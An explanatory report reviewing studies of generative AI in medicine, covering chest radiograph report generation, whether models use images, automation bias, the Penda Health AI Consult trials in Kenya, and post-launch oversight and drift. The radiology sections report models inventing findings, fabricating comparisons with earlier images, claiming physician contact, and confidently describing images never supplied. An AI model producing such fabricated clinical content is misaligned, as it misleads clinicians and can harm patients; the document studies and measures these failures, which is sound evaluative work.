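Lim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative evaluation of generative AI models for chest radiograph report generation*, tested five medical models on 478 patients at a Korean emergency department. Each patient had fever or respiratory symptoms and got a chest radiograph and a CT scan on the same day. The models received only the radiograph. Three chest radiologists scored the models' reports and the hospital's original ones without knowing who or what had written them. The CT scans showed which findings were really there.

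| Source of report | Unacceptable, clinically significant miss | Invented content | Clear language | Pneumothoraces found, of 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital radiologists | 13.9% | 0.1% | 78.1% | 7 |
| AIRead | 5.3% | 0.3% | 82.9% | 7 |
| MedGemma | 16.8% | 5.4% | 69.7% | 2 |
| MAIRA-2 | 24.5% | 17.4% | 78.4% | 5 |
| MedVersa | 25.9% | 12.3% | 88.4% | 4 |
| Lingshu | 43.0% | 11.0% | 88.0% | 0 |

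The two models with the clearest language, MedVersa and Lingshu, also had the most unacceptable misses, so a reviewer who judged the reports by how professional they sounded would have trusted these two most.

AIRead did better than the hospital's radiologists, but at least one of the study's authors is affiliated with its maker, Soombit.ai. A national strike by junior doctors also increased the radiologists' workload for part of the study. On the other hand, some radiologists may have seen the CT scan before they finished their report, which would have made them look better than they were.

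The "invented content" column counts only statements that nobody could have based on a single frontal radiograph. Some reports described changes since an earlier image that the model had never received. One MedVersa report mentioned communication with a physician, which could make a reader think someone had already told the treating team. MedVersa also reported a pneumothorax in a 35-year-old man who instead had fluid around his heart and left lung. The column's definition excludes this error because a radiograph can show a pneumothorax, but the finding was still invented, and it could lead a doctor to put a chest drain into someone who does not need one.

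When a model misses a finding, its report gives the reviewer nothing to question. Lingshu failed to report a large right pneumothorax in a 26-year-old man with chest pain, although the other four models described it. Radiologists also miss findings. *Effectiveness, Safety, and Workflow Burden of Large Language Model–Based Medical Report Generation*, a 2026 systematic review, cites a large study in which assessors found missed findings in 18.5 percent of their ratings of AI reports and 17.8 percent of their ratings of radiologists' reports.

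A report can also identify a finding correctly but place it on the wrong side. Chest radiographs normally show the patient's right side on the left of the picture, and a report that says "left" instead of "right" reads just as plausibly. If the finding is a collapsed lung, a doctor who relied on the report could put a drain into the healthy side and leave the collapsed lung untreated. To catch this error, the reviewer has to compare the report with the side marker on the image and with the side where the patient feels pain.

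The hardest error to detect occurs when the model bases its report on the text of the request rather than the image. If the request mentions fever and a cough, a model may report pneumonia because it is common in such patients. It will often be right, so its accuracy can look good even if it makes little use of the radiograph.

### Do the models use the image?

In *MIRAGE*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) asked leading models 200 questions about images that they had not attached, such as what type of fracture a chest radiograph showed. The models, which included GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, confidently described the missing image more than 60 percent of the time on average. With the kind of extra instructions researchers often add in such tests, most models did so 90 to 100 percent of the time.

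Asadi and colleagues also asked Gemini 3 Pro 200 times for a diagnosis from a missing heart tracing. A major heart attack was among its most common answers. In a hospital, a failed upload could set off a false emergency instead of an error message. "Normal" was also a common answer across the types of image they tested, and that answer would be worse than a false alarm for a patient who really was having a heart attack.

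The researchers then gave four models the questions from six standard image tests without the images. The models kept 70 to 80 percent of their usual accuracy on average. A small text-only language model, trained on the questions and answers from a chest radiograph test, beat both the leading models and the radiologists on new questions from the same test. The wording of the questions evidently gave away many of the answers, so the result is more informative about the test than about the models. Asadi and colleagues do not claim that models never use images.

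Other tests confirm that the best general models do use images. On cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, GPT-5 scored 80.89 percent with images and 67.56 percent without, according to *The Illusion of Readiness in Health AI* (2025). *MedRealMM* (2026), which uses real online consultations from China, found that patients' images raised the scores of leading models by 14 to 20 points.

Models built for medicine were worse at using images. The few in *MedRealMM* that accepted images gained less than 6 points from them. *JMed48k* (2026) tested 20 models on Japanese licensing exams, and the medical models scored no better than chance when the answer options appeared only in the image. A hospital therefore can't assume that a product made for medicine uses the image. It also can't assume that the product ignores it, because AIRead is a medical model and had only the radiograph to work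 from in the Korean study.

A hospital can test this before buying a tool by running the same request with the patient's image, with no image, and with another patient's image. The model should not draft a report when the image is missing, and the draft should change when the image does. Reading the draft closely cannot replace this test, because Asadi and colleagues found no noticeable difference between descriptions of real images and descriptions of missing ones.

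### AI drafts in live use

The best evidence on AI-drafted reports in routine care comes from Northwestern, where radiologists used the model between November 2023 and April 2024. Huang and colleagues compared 11,980 radiographs that radiologists reported with the AI draft to 11,980 that the same radiologists had reported before they had the drafts. The average time per report fell from 189 to 160 seconds, or 15.5 percent, while a comparison group of radiologists without the drafts showed no change. These results are now dated, and the model is small by current standards.

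Other radiologists reviewed 800 of the reports without knowing which had started as AI drafts, and found no difference in accuracy or writing quality. Radiologists later added corrections to 17 of the AI-assisted reports and 16 of the earlier ones. These results are more reassuring about common errors than rare ones, because someone has to notice a mistake to correct it.

The radiologists clearly did more than sign the drafts. The median amount of editing was 31 words per 100 words of draft for chest reports and 63 for reports on other parts of the body. The radiologists were specialists who could have written the whole report themselves, so the study can't show what a junior emergency doctor would do with the same draft.

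In *A DeepSeek-powered AI system for automated chest radiograph interpretation in clinical practice*, Bai, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied junior radiologists' reports on 296 patients at three Chinese hospitals. For each patient, one junior radiologist wrote a report with an AI draft and another wrote one without. The draft cut the average time from 148 to 121 seconds and raised the quality score from 4.12 to 4.36 out of 5. A senior radiologist checked both reports before the hospital issued one.

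With the draft, the junior radiologists diagnosed pneumonia in 52.4 percent of patients, compared with 36.1 percent without it. Bai and colleagues think the AI made them more confident, so that they turned possible diagnoses into definite ones. The increase could reflect correct diagnoses that they would otherwise have missed, or automation bias, and the higher rate alone isn't enough to tell which.

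### Readers given wrong suggestions

Kim, Schramm and colleagues (2025), in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, tested how radiologists' experience affects their response to a wrong AI suggestion. Nine radiologists in Munich each looked for aneurysms (bulges in an artery that can burst) on 20 brain scans, once with AI marks and once without, at least four weeks apart. On ten scans, the AI had marked a harmless feature as an aneurysm. The radiologists looked at the AI's marks before the original images. The table shows how often they rated an aneurysm as certainly absent where the AI had made a false mark.

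| Readers | Without AI | With the false mark |
|---|---|---|
| Trainees with up to a year in neuroradiology | 19 of 30 | 7 of 30 |
| Qualified radiologists | 18 of 30 | 14 of 30 |
| Qualified neuroradiologists | 19 of 30 | 19 of 30 |

The trainees also recommended follow-up MRI scans for 21 of the false marks, compared with 9 when they read the same scans without AI. But they also gained the most from the AI, which raised the share of real aneurysms they found from 69 percent to 100 percent. Each group had only three readers, so the exact sizes of these effects are uncertain.

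Earlier research suggests that experience gives less protection than the Munich result implies. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a 2023 experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7 to 19.8 percent among inexperienced readers and from 82.3 to 45.5 percent among very experienced ones.

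The Munich study tested only false alarms, but a newer mammography study also tested what happens when the AI misses a cancer. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that radiologists' median sensitivity on such cases was 71 percent without AI and 39 percent with it. Eye tracking showed that they also spent less time looking. Hall (2026), in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*, describes what appears to be the same study, with 14 missed cancers among 60 mammograms. At those rates, the typical radiologist found about ten of the 14 cancers without AI and only five or six with it.

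Radiologists can also make the opposite mistake of ignoring good advice. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) found that radiologists gave AI predictions too little weight and, on average, did no better with them than without them. In *The AI implementation gap in trauma radiography*, radiologists with optional access to AI missed 57 fractures that it had detected and found 37 that it had missed.

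### Image first, draft first, or only the queue

There is only weak direct evidence that looking at the image first protects against the AI's errors, though it seems the obvious protection, as with the text advice discussed earlier. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* describes an experiment by Pesapane and colleagues in which six breast radiologists read 200 mammograms, with 30 percent of the AI's ratings deliberately shifted by one category. When the radiologists saw the AI's rating first, they followed the wrong one in 65 of 180 cases. When they read the mammogram first, they changed a correct rating to match the AI's wrong one in 61 of 180.

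The small shifts were hard to recognise as errors, and a collapsed lung is a more definite finding than a borderline mammogram category. In a children's emergency department where doctors read the image first, AI helped them correct a wrong initial diagnosis in 4.1 percent of cases and led them to abandon a right one in 1.5 percent, so their diagnoses improved overall, according to *Real-life benefit of artificial intelligence-based fracture detection in a pediatric emergency department*.

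A third option is to hide the draft from the doctor and use the AI only to decide which images a radiologist reads first. Suppose a young man arrives with sudden pain on the right side of his chest, and his radiograph shows a pneumothorax, visible as a thin rim of air above the right lung. The table compares what would happen if the AI missed it and if the emergency doctor did.

| Order | The AI misses it | The doctor misses it, but the AI finds it |
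|---|---|---|
| Draft first | The doctor reads "no pneumothorax", glances at the image and may send him home | The draft names it and the doctor knows where to look |
| Image first | The doctor sees the rim of air, then has to decide whether to believe the draft | The draft prompts a second look |
| Queue only | No draft misleads the doctor, but the radiologist gets no warning | A radiologist reads the image early and can phone before he leaves |

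If the doctor and the AI both miss an abnormality, it doesn't help for the doctor to read the image before seeing the AI's output. Doing so may even make the doctor more confident, because two opinions seem to agree. Agarwal and colleagues found that radiologists treat their own information and the AI's prediction as if they were independent, even though both may rest on the same unclear image.

Huang and colleagues tested the queue option in silent mode on 97,651 radiographs over 11 weeks. The software searched the AI drafts for an unexpected pneumothorax that needed urgent attention. It raised 78 flags, about one a day, and 56 of them were for real pneumothoraces. It flagged 24 of the 33 cases that met the researchers' criteria for an urgent warning. Radiologists had described eight of the nine it missed as small, suspected or uncertain, so it would probably miss a thin rim of air like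 the young man's.

The flags appeared a median of 24 seconds after the examination, while radiologists took a median of 24.5 minutes to notify the treating team. The time saved would be less than this difference, since a radiologist would still have to see the flag, open the image and notify the team.

How much longer an unflagged patient waits depends on how the software reorders the queue. If 30 radiographs are waiting, each takes two minutes to read, and the young man's is tenth, a radiologist would normally finish his in 20 minutes. If the software only moves one flagged radiograph from behind his to the front, he waits two minutes longer. If it sorts the whole queue and puts the images it rates as normal at the end, he could wait an hour, or longer if new images keep going in ahead of his. A department can avoid most of this delay by moving urgent cases up without sending images rated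 as normal to the end, or by setting a maximum wait that the software cannot extend.

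## Does supervised AI improve patients' care?

An AI tool can help a doctor write a better plan without improving the patient's outcome. David Reich, chief clinical officer at Mount Sinai, called o1 quite accurate in KIOS's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than ER doctors* (2026), but said it was an open question how to use such models in clinical work to improve care. Researchers in Kenya, Nigeria and Israel have studied this question in clinics with real patients.

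### Notes, errors and outcomes

Evidence that a tool helps comes at three levels. Reviewers may rate documents and decisions as better, clinicians may make fewer errors, and patients may have better outcomes, such as faster recovery or a lower risk of death.

An AI tool can improve a doctor's notes without improving care, or improve care without improving the patient's health. If a tool reminds a doctor to record that a patient has no drug allergies, the note improves, but the doctor may have asked about allergies anyway. If it stops the doctor from prescribing an unnecessary antibiotic for a cold, it prevents an error, but the cold clears up in a week either way. A correct prescription also doesn't help a patient who can't afford the drug.

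Many studies in emergency departments stop at the first two levels. JUCM, a journal of urgent care medicine, summarises a Korean comparison of discharge notes for 50 emergency cases. Physicians' notes scored 4.23 out of 5 for completeness when written with AI help and 4.03 when written without it. The unedited AI drafts scored 4.34, so the physicians' editing made them slightly less complete. The physicians may have deleted useful facts or removed clutter, but the score doesn't show which.

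Xi (2026), in *Emergency department triaging decisions supported by artificial intelligence (AI)*, describes a study by Taylor and colleagues in which a triage tool helped nurses identify patients who needed critical care, and patients moved through the department faster. Both results are valuable, but neither shows that fewer patients came to harm.

### How AI Consult works

The fullest evidence on all three levels comes from Penda Health, which provides primary and urgent care day and night at 16 clinics in and around Nairobi, Kenya. Most patients see clinical officers, who have three years of training and a year of supervised practice, and who often have no specialist to ask.

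*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes how Penda built a tool called AI Consult for clinicians. The first version, in February 2024, gave advice only when a clinician clicked a button. Penda's quality team audited 100 cases and found no unsafe advice, but clinicians used the tool in only about 60 percent of visits and often ignored correct advice.

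In January 2025, Penda introduced a version that runs automatically. Whenever the clinician finishes a section of the electronic record, such as the history, the diagnosis or the drugs, the software sends the record so far to GPT-4o. The model returns a colour, a reason for it and a suggested action. Green appears as a tick and means no concerns. Yellow appears as a bell that the clinician can open or ignore. Red opens a pop-up that the clinician must acknowledge before continuing, though they can still leave the plan unchanged.

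Penda first considered running the check only when the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy. In testing, clinicians had often explained the plan to the patient by then and found it awkward to change. Penda also had to decide what should trigger a red alert. Missing vital signs did, but alerts about missing history details were so frequent that Penda relaxed that rule.

Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026), an NPR report, gives an example of a useful alert. Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer, thought a four-month-old boy with a fever and a stuffy nose had a cold. A yellow alert prompted her to check his heart because it was beating fast. She heard an abnormal sound, and a specialist confirmed a heart defect. Njeri finds the tool's advice helpful about half the time and rarely wrong.

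### Fewer errors in the 2025 study

From January to April 2025, Penda gave AI Consult to a randomly chosen half of its clinicians at each of 15 clinics. Korom and colleagues compared visits with and without the tool, nearly 40,000 in all. A panel of 108 physicians rated the notes from a random sample of 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool.

| Type of error | Relative reduction with AI Consult | Visits needed to avoid one error |
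|---|---|---|
| History-taking | 32% | 11.3 |
| Choice of tests | 10% | 27.8 |
| Diagnosis | 16% | 18.1 |
| Treatment | 13% | 13.9 |

These figures imply that the raters found a diagnostic error in about a third of visits conducted without the tool and a treatment error in more than half. Yet when Penda phoned patients eight days later, only 4.3 percent of those treated without the tool said they were not feeling better, versus 3.8 percent of those treated with it. The difference was not statistically significant, and fewer than four in ten patients answered the call. Even so, most of the errors the raters counted evidently did little harm in the first week.

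The raters also saw only the notes, so they could count a history-taking error when a clinician had asked about a symptom but not written down the answer. History-taking errors fell the most, and in that category better record-keeping is hardest to tell apart from better care. OpenAI, which makes GPT-4o, funded the study, took part in the analysis and selected the raters. Ratings by OpenAI's GPT-4.1 showed reductions of 19 percent in diagnosis errors and 22 percent in treatment errors, both larger than the reductions in the physicians' ratings. This is a reason not to rely on a language model alone to measure another one's effect.

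The tool had this effect only with a lot of help from managers. Penda tracked how often a visit ended with a red alert still unresolved, which it called the "left in red" rate. The software also ran in silent mode for clinicians without the tool, so Penda could calculate the same rate for them. In the first month, clinicians who saw the alerts left only a slightly smaller share of visits in red than those who did not. The rate fell substantially after Penda appointed a respected colleague at each clinic to coach the others and showed each clinician how their rate compared with their peers'.

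Clinicians also learned from the alerts. The share of their visits that initially set off a red alert fell from 45 to 35 percent during the study.

The "left in red" rate is easy to collect, but it treats every red alert as correct. A clinician who rightly rejects a false alert gets a worse score than one who accepts it. Ranking clinicians by this rate therefore encourages automation bias, unless someone also checks how often they accept bad advice.

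### The randomised trial

Four days after that study ended, a randomised trial of a nearly identical tool began at all 16 clinics. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues reported it in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (*Nature Medicine*, 2026). They randomly assigned 52 clinical officers to work with AI Consult and 51 to work without it, and enrolled 9,691 patients.

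The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, meaning that the patient came back with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned care at a higher level, or suffered a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis, an inappropriate prescription or death. Research assistants phoned the patients on days 3 and 14, and two family physicians judged each reported event. Neither the assistants nor the physicians knew who had used the tool.

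| | With AI Consult | Without AI Consult |
|---|---|---|
| Patients analysed | 4,693 | 4,654 |
| Treatment failure within 14 days | 102 (2.2%) | 94 (2.0%) |
| Hospital admission or death | 14 (0.3%) | 17 (0.4%) |
| Median length of consultation | 11 minutes | 11 minutes |

The raw rate of treatment failure was slightly higher with the tool. After Agweyu and colleagues adjusted for the clinic and the clinical officer, the odds of failure were 23 percent lower with the tool, with a 95 percent interval from 45 percent lower to 8 percent higher (odds ratio 0.77, interval 0.55 to 1.08). The trial therefore did not establish a difference. The estimated absolute difference was five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with a range from 13 fewer to one more.

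An adjustment can reverse the direction of a result if the groups are spread unevenly across the clinics, as they were in this trial. One clinic had 1,088 patients with the tool and 401 without, and another had 90 with it and 585 without. The figures below are invented to show how the reversal works.

| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic with sicker patients | 30 of 1,000 fail (3%) | 16 of 400 fail (4%) |
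| Clinic with healthier patients | 3 of 400 fail (0.75%) | 10 of 1,000 fail (1%) |
| Both clinics together | 33 of 1,400 fail (2.4%) | 26 of 1,400 fail (1.9%) |

The AI group does better at each clinic but worse in total, because most of its patients come from the clinic with sicker people. The adjusted figure is therefore the better measure of the trial's result. Estimated results were better with the tool at 14 of the 16 clinics, but these are not 14 independent successes, because the statistical model moves each clinic's estimate towards the average.

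The notes clearly improved. Six Kenyan family physicians reviewed 2,000 visits, and the odds of a better rating were 74 percent higher for the diagnosis, 68 percent higher for the completeness of the note and 71 percent higher for the treatment plan. But Agweyu and colleagues found no clear difference in specific treatments, including antibiotics for fever, malaria drugs, and care for high blood pressure or malnourished children, though some of these comparisons involved few patients. The tool cost about 4 US cents per patient, and spending on antibiotics fell by about 15 cents per patient.

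### What clinicians did with the red alerts

The physicians also reviewed 1,000 red alerts from the trial. They judged the advice definitely or mostly safe and appropriate in 918 cases, neutral in 40, and unsafe or inappropriate to some degree in 42. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232.

Clinicians rejected 232 of the 1,000 alerts. Only 82 alerts were neutral or unsafe, so clinicians must have rejected at least 150 of the 918 sound ones, or 16 percent. Some of that advice may have been sound in principle but impractical for the patient. But the reviewers judged the clinician's response to the alert unjustified in 716 cases. In at least 484 of those, the clinician followed the advice fully or in part, so outright rejection was not the only problem. A clinician who follows only part of the advice may still omit a test the patient needs.

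The reviewers looked only at red alerts, so their figures can't show how often the tool displayed green when the clinician had made a serious mistake.

### Why the trial found no clear benefit

AI Consult may not improve patients' outcomes. Most people who visit a primary care clinic recover anyway, and the raw failure rates were almost equal. But the interval also includes a benefit that many clinics would pay 4 cents for.

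The trial had too few failures to settle this. Agweyu and colleagues had planned it to detect a halving of the failure rate, from 2 to 1 percent, which is a lot to expect from any advisory tool. A standard formula gives the number of patients each group needs for an 80 percent chance of detecting a fall from rate *p*₁ to rate *p*₂:

patients per group = 7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₁ − *p*₂)² × 1.5

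The final 1.5 is the trial's own adjustment, made because patients of the same clinician tend to have similar results. The totals below do not adjust for patients who drop out.

| Fall in treatment failures | Patients needed in total |
|---|---|
| From 2% to 1% | about 7,000 |
| From 2% to 1.5% | about 32,000 |
| From 2% to 1.75% | about 139,000 |

Bilal Mateen, one of the trial's authors, also told NPR that detecting a meaningful difference would take about 139,000 people. The earlier study suggests why the effect might be this small. In that study, the tool prevented about 72 treatment errors per 1,000 visits, or one in every 13.9. If one in 20 of those errors would have led to a treatment failure, the tool would prevent about 3.6 failures per 1,000 patients, too few for this trial to reliably distinguish from none.

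Fourteen days may also have been too short. If Njeri had sent the boy with the heart defect home and his cold had cleared up, the trial would probably have counted his visit as a success. High blood pressure takes years to cause damage. But clinicians with the tool diagnosed it no more often (4.7 percent of the adults assessed, compared with 5.5 percent without the tool), so longer follow-up might not have shown a benefit there.

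The tool may also have given good advice that clinicians did not follow. The trial added no incentives to use it, and the 2025 study had found little effect on unresolved alerts until Penda began coaching. The comparison group may have benefited from AI Consult too, which would make the groups more alike. Half of Penda's clinicians had used it until four days before the trial, so some clinicians in the comparison group had presumably already learned from its alerts. Colleagues at the same clinic could also pass on what they had learned.

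The evidence is not enough to show which of these explanations is right, but it makes a large short-term benefit unlikely at clinics like Penda's, which already had regular audits and feedback. The result is less informative for emergency departments, because the trial excluded patients who needed immediate stabilisation or referral, and only 136 of the patients analysed were over 55.

### A check by doctors who saw the patient

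In both Kenyan studies, reviewers judged the quality of care by reading notes. In the working paper *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026) tested that method at two private outpatient clinics in Kano, Nigeria. Community health workers examined 660 patients and wrote a plan for each, which they could revise after a language model commented on it. Neither the original nor the revised plan affected the patient's care.

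A physician at the clinic then examined and treated the same patient independently. Afterwards, the physician compared the health worker's two plans without being told which one was revised. The researchers also offered patients with relevant symptoms tests for malaria, urinary tract infection and anaemia as a more objective check. Because of a software error, physicians initially saw the plans in a fixed order, so their ratings come from 491 later visits.

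After seeing the model's advice, the health workers changed the prescription for 54 percent of patients and the diagnosis for 41 percent, and they said the model helped them give better care in 95 percent of visits. But the physicians found at least one error in 64 percent of the original plans and in nearly as many of the revised ones. The revised plans were 2.5 percentage points less likely to leave out a necessary drug, but they included more tests that the physicians thought unhelpful. According to the laboratory results, the advice led health workers to drop some malaria tests that would have been negative, but to add tests for urinary infection and anaemia that came back negative. It did not significantly increase the number of cases they detected.

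Three academic doctors read the notes for 59 of the patients and found that the share of plans with errors was 16 percentage points lower for the revised plans than for the original ones. But the physicians who had examined the same patients found a difference of only 4 points, which could be due to chance.

If the health worker never asks about a symptom, neither the model nor a reader of the notes can take it into account. Both check the plan against the note, so a reader may approve of model advice that is wrong for the patient. This may partly explain why ratings of notes improved so much in Kenya while outcomes hardly changed. However, the academic doctors were not necessarily wrong. Much of the disagreement seems to concern patients with uncontrolled high blood pressure, for whom the academics expected more benefit from the extra treatment the model recommended.

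In the Nigerian study, the model made an average of 3.75 recommendations per patient, and health workers followed about a third of them. They were only slightly better than chance at choosing the recommendations that brought their plan closer to the physician's. They were free to reject bad advice, but mostly lacked the knowledge to recognise it. Health workers with a three-year diploma may struggle with this more than physicians would, and many of these patients had more complicated cases than the workers usually see.

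### SHAKED in an Israeli emergency department

Most AI tools that emergency departments have tried are older than language models. The systematic review *Real-World Implementation and Evaluation of AI-Driven Clinical Decision Support in Emergency Medicine* found that the most common method was the random forest, which combines many simple decision trees. One exception is SHAKED, which uses several language models to suggest diagnoses and treatments to physicians at Rambam Health Care Campus, a hospital in Haifa, Israel.

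Yesil (2026), in *Doctors Stop Using ED AI As Shifts Progress*, summarises the pilot published in *Nature Medicine*. The pilot covered 1,138 patients over four weeks in two parallel units, only one of which had the tool. Expert reviewers rated 99 of 100 sampled outputs clinically appropriate, and the researchers recorded no adverse events. Patients stayed an average of 4.9 hours in both units. Specialist consultations took 9.4 minutes less with the tool, but the difference was not statistically significant.

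Physicians' use of SHAKED fell from 68 percent at the start of the study to 30 percent at the end. They also used it less as each shift went on, with the odds of opening it falling by 28 percent for every additional hour. At that rate, a physician who opened it for half of their patients at the start of a shift would open it for about one in five after four hours.

Yesil blames fatigue, which could explain the decline within a shift, although crowding later in the day could too. Fatigue does not explain the decline over four weeks, since doctors presumably worked similar shifts throughout. They may have found that the tool seldom gave them new information, or that opening it took too long. The odds of using it were about three times as high when a case involved a radiology consultation, which suggests that they still found it useful for some decisions.

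Low use makes any benefit hard to detect. If the tool saved 20 minutes for each patient whose doctor opened it, and doctors opened it for 30 percent of patients, the average saving across the unit would be only 6 minutes per patient. The pilot also can't establish that SHAKED is safe. Even if all 1,138 patients had been in the unit with the tool, seeing no adverse events would be consistent with a true rate as high as about 1 in 380. A copy of the registry entry on Syfrah (2025) lists the evaluation as observational, so the two units may have differed in ways other than the tool.

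The hospital's own accounts are more enthusiastic. Ynetnews' *A New Era of Emergency Medicine* (2026) reports the developers' claim that SHAKED has cut the time to admit a patient by an hour and the wait for a specialist by 25 minutes. *Rambam-Developed AI System Identifies Hidden Medical Emergencies* (2026), from the hospital's supporters at AFORAM, describes a 13-year-old with muscle pain whose blood tests led the tool to warn of dangerously low potassium. Doctors confirmed the diagnosis and treated him at once. The tool may well have helped that boy, but success stories don't show how many patients it misled or delayed. The time savings may come from a later period than the pilot, and a hospital would need a comparison group to attribute them to the tool.

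Some alerts don't depend on a busy doctor opening them. *Artificial intelligence (AI)-triggered rapid response notifications were associated with lower mortality* (Xi, 2026) describes a study by Nahass and colleagues of software that automatically called a hospital's rapid response team when it predicted that a patient was deteriorating. Fewer inpatients died with the system in place. The software was an older kind of prediction model, and the association does not prove that it saved lives. But unlike advice on a screen, the alert brought a team with the time and skill to assess the patient.

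### Testing a tool in stages

A department can learn most about a new tool at the least risk by testing it in three stages, each with its own measures.

| Stage | What happens | Measures to add |
|---|---|---|
| Silent mode | Staff don't see the outputs | Errors by type, severity and patient group; time to produce an output |
| Small supervised pilot | A few clinicians use the tool and others review its outputs afterwards | Catch rate, false overrides, delay, workload, use through the shift, harm |
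| Randomised trial | Chance decides which clinicians, shifts or departments have the tool | Patient outcomes, overall and by subgroup |

Silent mode should come first because it can reveal that a tool is dangerous before the tool affects anyone. A hospital that already uses a tool can still review its past outputs, as researchers did for the first version of Penda's tool in *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*. Either way, the reviewers should look at cases in which the tool raised no concern, as well as its warnings.

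In the pilot, an independent reviewer has to decide which outputs were wrong and then check what the clinician did with them. If clinicians correct 24 of 40 wrong outputs, the measured catch rate is 60 percent, but with so few errors, the true rate could be from about 45 to 75 percent. The SHAKED reviewers found only one inappropriate output in a sample of 100, and one error is far too few to estimate a catch rate. Departments with a tool this accurate will need a much larger sample or simulated errors.

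Clinicians' own reports are a poor way to measure the model's errors. In Nigeria, health workers reported an error by the model in only 0.5 percent of visits, yet 56 percent of the workers said at the end of the study that it sometimes made errors. They had to write an explanation for each error they reported, which probably discouraged reporting.

The pilot should measure delay and workload alongside acceptance, since clinicians may accept more of a tool's advice while treatment slows down. The conference abstract *Integrating a Large Language Model Into Sepsis Predictive Tool Improves Clinical Acceptance* (2026) measures both clinicians' acceptance of a sepsis alert in an emergency department and the time to antibiotics. Time measurements should cover whole shifts and several weeks, because a pilot of SHAKED that lasted only its first few days would have missed the collapse in use.

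DECIDE-AI, published in 2022 by an international group of researchers, is a reporting guideline for small, early studies of AI decision support in live care. Researchers who follow it report who used the tool and in what setting, how people interacted with it, what errors and harms occurred, and whether the tool changed during the study. Yesil calls the SHAKED pilot a "DECIDE-AI stage 1 trial", but the guideline sets no standard for how well a tool must perform, so a study can follow it fully and still show that a tool is useless. CONSORT-AI, which Agweyu and colleagues followed, is the corresponding guideline for randomised trials.

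An emergency department may be a better place than primary care to test whether a tool improves outcomes, because more of its patients do badly. By the formula above, detecting a one-fifth reduction in failures would take about 52,000 patients if the usual failure rate is 2 percent, but fewer than 10,000 if it is 10 percent. The outcome should also be one the tool could plausibly change, such as missed heart attacks for a tool that checks discharge decisions. Length of stay, the main outcome in the SHAKED registry entry, depends heavily on things no diagnostic tool controls, such as whether a ward bed is free.

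The Penda trial had too few patients over 55 to show whether the tool helped or harmed older people. There were 136 of them, and at Penda's overall failure rate they would have had about three treatment failures. A department that treats many older patients, or many who don't speak its main language, has to plan to recruit enough of them to measure the tool's effect on that group.

A trial that compares clinicians with and without a tool also can't show how much their supervision contributes. If patients do better with the tool, the clinicians may have caught its errors, or it may have made few that mattered. To test the supervision, researchers could give every clinician the same tool and randomly vary how they review its output. For example, some triage nurses could record their own rating before seeing the software's, while others see the software's rating straight away. Researchers could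 then compare missed emergencies and waiting times between the two groups.

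## How is supervision kept working after launch?

A pilot or trial measures how a tool and its reviewers perform over a few weeks or months. After that, the supplier may replace the model, and the mix of patients may change. Doctors also get used to agreeing with the output, and they may lose skills they no longer practise, including those needed to notice the tool's errors.

### What changes after launch

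The language model behind a product often changes, as it did halfway through the Boston chat study. A product can also take on new tasks. Australia's medical device regulator, the Therapeutic Goods Administration, found "scope creep" and inadequate monitoring in some AI scribes (software that drafts notes from a consultation), according to The Medical Republic's *TGA flags compliance action on AI scribes as review finds safety concerns* (2026). If a scribe begins to suggest diagnoses, doctors who have learned to check its notes for invented findings may not be ready to check the diagnoses.

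A model can also get worse without anyone changing it, a problem researchers call drift. *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* lists possible causes, including changes in patients, clinical practice, devices and coding systems. In covariate shift, the inputs change, for example because a new laboratory analyser reports slightly higher potassium levels. In concept drift, the same inputs come to mean something different, as a fever and dry cough did in early 2020. *From Algorithm to Bedside* describes the Covid-19 pandemic as a natural experiment in which older models performed unpredictably.

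Drift does more damage if reviewers become less careful at the same time. Suppose a model is wrong in 2 percent of 10,000 outputs and reviewers catch 60 percent of the errors, so 80 reach patients. If the error rate doubles to 4 percent and the catch rate falls to 40 percent, 240 reach patients. That is three times as many, but corrections have risen only from 120 to 160, which a manager could easily take as a sign that supervision is working.

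### The Epic sepsis model

The best-known warning about using a model without testing it locally concerns an older prediction model. Epic, which makes hospital record software, supplied it to warn staff of sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. Wong and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, examined the model's scores for 38,455 hospital stays at Michigan Medicine. The model missed 1,709 of the 2,552 patients with sepsis, or 67 percent, although it raised an alert in 18 percent of all stays. Only about one alert in eight was for a patient with sepsis.

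Even staff who checked every alert carefully would have received none for two thirds of the patients with sepsis. Epic objected that hospitals need to tune the model before using it, but that is also a reason to test it locally. Cognizant's *Who is accountable when clinical AI gets it wrong?* (2026) notes that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had not cleared the model, so only the hospitals' own governance applied to it.

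The Michigan result shows that a hospital can use a tool widely without knowing how well it works on its own patients. It doesn't show that the model got worse over time. A local test before launch also gives the hospital a baseline, which it needs to tell later whether performance has fallen.

### Twelve deployments with no reported mechanism

Yesil (2026), in *AI Deployment Ends Clinician Safety Oversight*, describes a review of 12 studies of clinical AI deployments and concludes that human oversight "vanishes" when the software goes live. Nearly all the projects had involved doctors in development and testing, but none of the studies reported a formal mechanism for clinicians to keep overseeing the tool after launch.

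That goes further than the finding he reports. Papers about a deployment tend to cover its design and first results, and may omit a monthly safety meeting because it seems routine. Yesil does not name the review or explain what it counted as a formal mechanism, so informal arrangements may have been left out too. The sample is also small. Even if the 12 studies were a random sample and described everything the hospitals did, finding no such mechanism in any of them would be compatible with up to 22 percent of all deployments having one.

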